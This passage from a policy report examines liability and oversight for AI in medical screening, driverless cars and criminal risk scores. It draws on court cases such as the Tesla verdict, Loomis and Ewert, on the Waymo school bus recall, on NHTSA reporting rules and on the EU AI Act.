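The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. But once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused her injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that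 it is likely. The maker may try to rebut these presumptions.

In the mammogram example, the maker's own tests might show that the program missed far more cancers on her clinic's type of scanner than the company claimed in its sales material. That would be strong evidence of a defect. If the program performed as claimed, she would probably still lose her case.

Makers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence for some products. They can't blame a faulty software update they controlled, or pay the patient less because a doctor also made a mistake. A hospital that builds a program for its own use counts as the manufacturer.

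A patient has three years to sue, counted from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, but she has up to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### The Tesla verdict in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

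A driver using a Level 2 system has to supervise it, so McGee was plainly at fault. Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla was too. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports their claims that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two amounts are Tesla's share of about $129 million in total losses.

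Under the EU's new directive, the victims could have claimed the full $129 million from Tesla if the car was defective, because another person's fault doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes. Tesla could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee. But the directive provides only for compensation, so it would not have given the victims the other $200 million.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million, though the article doesn't give the figure.

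Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and its one-third share of the blame for the crash doesn't measure that.

Causation is the bigger threat to the claim. Tesla told the court in a filing that McGee's recklessness, not any defect, caused the collision, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). If the judges agree, the claim fails. The appeal was still pending when the report was published on 9 November 2026.

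### Crashes and traffic offences without a driver

A Level 4 car has no driver to share the blame. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company, usually the carmaker or the software developer, to take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat. That person must still insure the car and take over if it gives a proper warning. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

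Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. An injured pedestrian claims from the car's insurer and has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that the software was defective. The insurer pays her and can then claim against the manufacturer, which leaves the difficult argument about software to two companies that can afford experts. Her claim could still be hard to prove if the records don't show whether the car or a person was driving. The government planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force only in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to test it.

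In California, police who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn couldn't write an ordinary ticket, because there was no driver to receive it. Since July 2026, they have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the company must forward it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict the company's permit.

### Loomis and the secret formula

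Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited that rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision.

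Loomis appealed on three grounds, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He argued that he couldn't check whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information, because Northpointe kept its formula secret. He also argued that using a score based on data about groups violated his right to an individual sentence. Finally, he objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

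The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. It reasoned that a judge who weighs a score with other factors still gives an individual sentence, and that a tool that ignored sex would give inaccurate scores for both men and women. The court also accepted the sentencing judge's statement that he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS.

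The court's reasoning on secrecy is weak. A defendant can check the answers on the form but not the formula that turns them into a score. Loomis could see that the report listed 12 earlier arrests, but not how much they added to his score. The court pointed out that the judge had the same report as Loomis, but that only means the judge couldn't check the formula either.

The court did restrict how judges use the scores. A score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge has to give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports that include a score must also carry these warnings:

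- The company keeps the weights and the calculation secret.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change.
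- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Judges may find the restrictions hard to follow. The court lets them use a low score to keep someone out of prison, but a defendant with a high score misses that chance, so the score does help to determine who goes to prison. *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica article republished by Urban Milwaukee, also says that a high score will make it much harder to avoid incarceration, other things being equal. The judge cited Loomis's score when ruling out probation, even though Loomis's report already included a warning that scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison.

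Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wanted judges who consider a risk tool to explain their reasoning on the record. She also criticised the court for refusing to let Northpointe submit a brief when the justices were struggling to understand how COMPAS worked.

### Ewert and the untested tools

Jeffrey Ewert, a prisoner from the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, had more success. Canada's prison service used five tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, which their developers had tested mostly on people who weren't Indigenous. The law required the service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled 7–2 that the service had broken this law. The service had long known that the tools might be culturally biased but kept using them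 without checking, although the research would have been feasible.

Ewert only had to prove that the service had failed to check the tools, not that they were wrong about him. This rule is much better for prisoners, who can't run validation studies themselves. Wisconsin hadn't checked COMPAS on its own population either, but the court there required only a warning.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. He won only a declaration that the Correctional Service had broken the law. He would still have to ask a court to review any particular decision about him, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018). Winning the declaration had taken 18 years, according to Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*.

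The Correctional Service of Canada has since published some checks. Its *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2024) reports that a separate scale, which helps set a prisoner's first security level, still has predictive validity for Indigenous men. A scale can predict well and still put people in stricter prisons than they need. Indigenous women have tried to bring a class action over that complaint. *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive involving Indigenous women* (Schofield, 2025) reports that the appeal court upheld the refusal to certify the class action but let the lead plaintiff amend her claim.

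### What a defendant needs for an appeal

An appeal court can change an unjust sentence, but the person sentenced can rarely get damages. Judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their decisions in court, so that they can decide cases without fear of the losing side. The company that made the tool will argue that the tool only advised the judge. Even the EU's new directive would seldom help, because it covers injury and damage to property or data, but not time in prison.

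To win an appeal against his sentence in Wisconsin, a defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an irrelevant or improper factor. He therefore needs to know that a tool scored him, which facts went into the score, how well the tool works for people like him, and how much weight the judge gave the score. Later defendants would also benefit if appeal courts explained their decisions, but Malaysia's High Court gave no reasons when it cut one of the AI-assisted sentences.

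A defendant doesn't always need the formula to find out how much a mistake affected the score. If the form records five returns to custody when there was only one, the court could have the company run the program again with the correct number and compare the two scores.

A rerun may not reveal a fault in the formula itself, such as counting the same conviction twice. An expert has to inspect the formula to find such a fault, under a confidentiality order if necessary. The EU already expects its courts to handle trade secrets this way in product liability cases. Someone facing prison should arguably have at least as much access to the evidence as someone claiming for a ruined bicycle.

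### Where nobody answers

When AI misses a cancer or causes a crash, the injured person can usually sue somebody, so the claim that AI leaves nobody responsible is mostly wrong in these cases. A more common problem is that the person held responsible had little chance of preventing the error. If a radiologist pays for a software mistake that most of her colleagues would also have missed, the patient is compensated but the software's maker has no reason to improve it.

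There are still gaps in liability. In the earlier example of autonomous screening, software cleared 60,000 women, 12 of whom had cancer. If the software performed as promised and the programme chose its cut-off carefully, those 12 women may have no claim against anyone. Radiologists also miss cancers without negligence, but the programme chose in advance roughly how many to miss, which is a good argument for compensating the women whether or not anyone was at fault. The EU directive allows national compensation schemes, but only for people harmed by defective products. Women harmed by overdiagnosis are even worse off, because they never find out that they have anything to claim for.

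Accountability is weakest in Louisiana's parole system. A moderate risk score on TIGER automatically rules out parole, so the prisoner has no reasoned decision to appeal. He can challenge the law as unconstitutional, but a court could uphold it without checking whether his score was right.

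## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing a system

Lawsuits and appeals follow harm, but regulators can act earlier by keeping a system out of use or stopping it when it gets worse. Medical software needs permission before clinics can buy it, while American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the government checks later. Courts can often adopt a risk score without outside approval.

| | Medical software | Driverless cars in the US | Risk scores in US courts |
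|---|---|---|---|
| Who lets it into use | The FDA in the US, a certification body in Europe | The manufacturer, plus a state permit in places such as California | A legislature, court system or state agency |
| Evidence beforehand | Tests of accuracy, often on stored scans | Compliance with equipment standards | Sometimes a validation study |
| Checks afterwards | Reports of serious incidents, sometimes live monitoring | Crash reports and defect investigations | Occasional studies of rearrest |
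| Who can stop it | Regulators, certification bodies, the maker or the clinic | NHTSA through recalls, some states through permits, the company | The body that adopted it, or an appeal court |

### Permission to sell medical software

Makers get most AI programs for reading scans onto the American market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the programs are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Makers can often do this with stored scans, without a clinical trial. A new kind of product gets a fuller review. For IDx-DR, which detects eye disease, the FDA considered a study of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The program found about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

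In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk medical devices. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which examines the evidence and the maker's quality controls and later audits the maker. Vara's autonomous triage is certified as Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes.

Both systems regulate a product according to the purpose its maker states. A general chatbot that nobody sells for diagnosis doesn't need approval as a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

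### Software that changes, and drift

Approval applies to a particular version, but makers want to keep improving their software. The FDA therefore lets a maker submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. For example, a company might plan to retrain its program on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if sensitivity on a fixed set of test scans doesn't fall. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can make those changes without asking again. Other changes that could significantly affect safety need a new review. In Europe, the notified body has to approve substantial changes.

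A system's accuracy can also change while its software stays the same, for example because a clinic buys a new X-ray machine or starts screening younger women. This is called drift. Makers must report serious incidents to regulators, but these reports are a poor way to detect drift in cancer screening, because a missed cancer may appear more than a year later and the woman's doctors may not know that software had cleared her scan.

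### How ATMON is meant to work

Vara says its monitoring system, ATMON, made the certificate for autonomous triage possible. ATMON first sets an operating point for each site, the threshold below which the software may report a scan as normal. It then tracks changes in the mammography equipment, the condition of the system and daily performance signals. If any of these moves outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

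This is the maker's own account, and it omits which daily signals ATMON uses, where the limits are and how often a site has crossed them. One plausible signal is the share of scans that the software clears. Suppose a site screens 100 women a day and the software normally clears 60% of them. A new machine then makes all the scans look slightly less suspicious, and the share rises to 70%. On one day that could be chance, because the share would normally vary between about 50% and 70%. The five-day average would normally stay between about 56% and 64%, so an average of 70% would be a clear warning.

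Counting missed cancers would take far longer. In the earlier example of autonomous screening, clearing 70% of women instead of 60% doubled the number of cancers among those cleared, from 12 to 24 per 100,000 women screened. At a site that screens 25,000 women a year, that is an increase from three to six, and some would take two years to surface. A daily monitor can therefore detect signs that accuracy may have changed, but counting the missed cancers still requires someone to follow up the women whom the software cleared.

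If ATMON checked one signal daily and tripped whenever the signal left the range that covers 95% of ordinary days, it would send a site back to full reading about 12 times in 250 working days when nothing was wrong. A wider range would prevent most of these false alarms, but ATMON would then detect real faults later. When a site that had been clearing 60% of scans returns to full reading, its radiologists suddenly have two and a half times as many to read, so a programme can't rely on this safeguard if it has already moved its radiologists to other work.

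### Carmakers that certify themselves

In most countries a new vehicle needs official clearance before launch, but American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* explains. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, can check the certification afterwards. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights, but not whether software can drive safely. A company can therefore add driving software to an ordinary car that meets the standards without first proving to NHTSA that the software is safe.

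Tesla's Cybercab, by contrast, has trouble with the equipment standards because it has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began commercial rides in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the audit will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to the car. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, although Tesla launched with only dozens on the streets, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026).

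NHTSA then ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath by 30 September. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) identifies the brakes as the hardest point for Tesla, because the standard requires a foot control and the Cybercab has none. That rule still applies, although NHTSA has proposed updating it and a brake pedal may well be useless in a car that nobody on board can drive. Companies can apply for an exemption, and Zoox received one for its own vehicle, but Tesla has none.

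The public version of Tesla's reply contains no information (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told International Business Times that regulators could take years to resolve a dispute over Tesla's reading of the rules, while the cars stay on the road.

### Crash reports and the child in Santa Monica

Because nobody tests the driving beforehand, NHTSA depends heavily on learning about problems quickly. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For systems at Level 3 and above, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Companies must report less serious crashes of those systems by the middle of the following month. A company that fails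 to report can be penalized up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism. The agency declines to add requirements for total mileage or independent verification of reports, arguing that checking each report first would delay important information and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This approach makes sense for spotting a single alarming crash, but not for detecting a rise in a fleet's crash rate. The order runs for three years, to April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

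The order's reporting process worked quickly after a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Waymo told NHTSA that day. On 28 January, Waymo filed the required report and NHTSA opened an investigation (NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)).

The girl had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from between two vehicles. The self-driving car was travelling at 17 mph before it braked, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency. The girl had minor injuries.

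Waymo said that its car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). That comparison covers braking after she appeared. NHTSA is also asking whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, with children around at drop-off time. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone ended about 40 feet back. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly, and a model that starts the human driver at the car's speed doesn't account for that.

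### The school bus recall

The order doesn't require a report when a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything, because that isn't a crash. NHTSA opened its first inquiry because of a media report. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, past its extended stop arm and near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the inquiry on 17 October, notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that other such incidents were likely.

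Waymo traced the fault to a software update dated 20 August, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, which affected an existing feature meant to stop cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed, so testing the two parts separately could easily have missed the problem.

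Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. A week later Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. In her email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), she asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December, after every affected car had received the new software. A software recall like this creates a public record of the fault and the remedy, which NHTSA can later check against what happened, while the cars stay on the road.

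By late January the Austin district had documented 23 incidents, and its spokesperson told Blad that violations had continued after the recall. One took place at about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January, as a bus was picking up pupils. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November update was meant to stop the software from setting off too early by itself, and it couldn't prevent violations caused by a remote agent's wrong answer.

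On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after Waymo had completed the fix.

The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the query came almost a year later. If incidents had continued at the same monthly rate, about 85% of them would have come after the fix, and more if Waymo's cars were driving more miles. A share of 60% would mean a large improvement. Still, the recall was supposed to solve the problem, and only reducing the number of cars that pass school buses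 is a poor result for a remedy that Waymo had installed in every vehicle.

Waymo told The Straits Times that it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). That is encouraging, but few school buses run in summer, and the count excludes violations that drew no citation.

The Austin district couldn't stop the cars and had to keep asking Waymo to stay away during the school run. A company can restrict its service while it works on a fix. In another 2026 recall, Waymo's software could slow a car and then drive it into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, before it had a final remedy. A similar restriction around school hours in Austin would have reduced Waymo's rides, but it would have protected children while the company found out whether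 the update worked.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Companies need state permits to run driverless cars in California, so the state can stop a service faster than a recall can. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally safe for a Level 4 car, but the software had failed to detect that she was underneath.

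About three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The state's Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers. Cruise soon stopped driverless trips across the United States, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Losing the regulators' trust did at least as much to end the service as the crash itself, which gives other companies a strong reason to disclose bad footage promptly.

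### Who checks a risk score

No American agency regulates risk scores as the FDA regulates medical AI. A legislature or court system adopts a tool. The company that sells it, a university or the agency that uses it may test it. In Louisiana, the department that helped develop TIGER also approves it, so no independent reviewer has to agree that the score is accurate enough to be used to rule out parole.

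Requirements to repeat the test vary by jurisdiction. California requires agencies that use bail tools to validate them at least every three years. Federal law requires the Department of Justice to review and validate PATTERN, the risk tool for federal prisoners, every year and publish the results. These rules cover bail and prison, not sentencing. Wisconsin allowed courts to use COMPAS in sentencing without a local study.

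Few, if any, court systems appear to have withdrawn a sentencing tool because it predicted badly. One reason is that few places have set a minimum standard, so a poor result has no automatic consequence. Catalonia's RisCanvi missed 84% of reoffenders in the test described earlier, but officials can keep using it because there is no agreed limit on missed cases. Even when Canada's Supreme Court found that the prison service had failed to check its tools properly, the court didn't order the service to stop using them.

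A mediocre tool may be worth keeping, since judges might predict worse without it. This can be tested, and the agency that wants to keep the tool should have to test it. It would help if permission to use a score expired after three years unless a local study had been published. Officials could then no longer keep a score simply because nobody had studied it.

*Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) describes a decision framework that agencies could use to buy and use AI systems responsibly. The AI task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, released the framework in March 2026. Three case studies followed in September, applying its steps to police software that drafts incident reports, general AI tools for public defenders, and AI that classifies prisoners. The same tool may raise different questions depending on its purpose, the people it affects, its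 data and the staff available to oversee it.

None of the three case studies covers sentencing, though the one on prisons comes closest. They use hypothetical cases and don't rate particular products. The framework could help a careful agency choose a tool, but it is only guidance, so agencies can ignore it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and design the systems to record events automatically. They must also achieve appropriate accuracy, monitor the systems after launch and report serious incidents. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them and suspend use of any that appears to present a serious risk.

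The EU's AI Act treats medical AI as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, so Vara's software qualifies. Other high-risk uses include tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law to a case, and tools that authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. The Act bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality traits. Driverless cars come mainly under separate European vehicle rules.

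The Act may still not cover some court tools. It excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, and lawyers could argue over whether this exclusion applies to a fixed points score. Most of the tools described in this report are used outside the EU, with RisCanvi as the main exception.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors despite being trained in AI, which suggests that awareness isn't enough. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors a supervisor catches.

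The EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits a system's risks and degree of autonomy, so a screening programme could supervise the software as a whole rather than have a doctor read every scan. Article 14 calls for oversight by people, so Vara's claim that ATMON provides the continuous human oversight the Act will require goes too far if it means the software alone. A programme would need named staff who receive ATMON's warnings, understand them and can switch off autonomous reading themselves.

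These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect in July and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including those in courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the meantime, medical software must meet the existing device rules, but a court's risk score needs no comparable approval.
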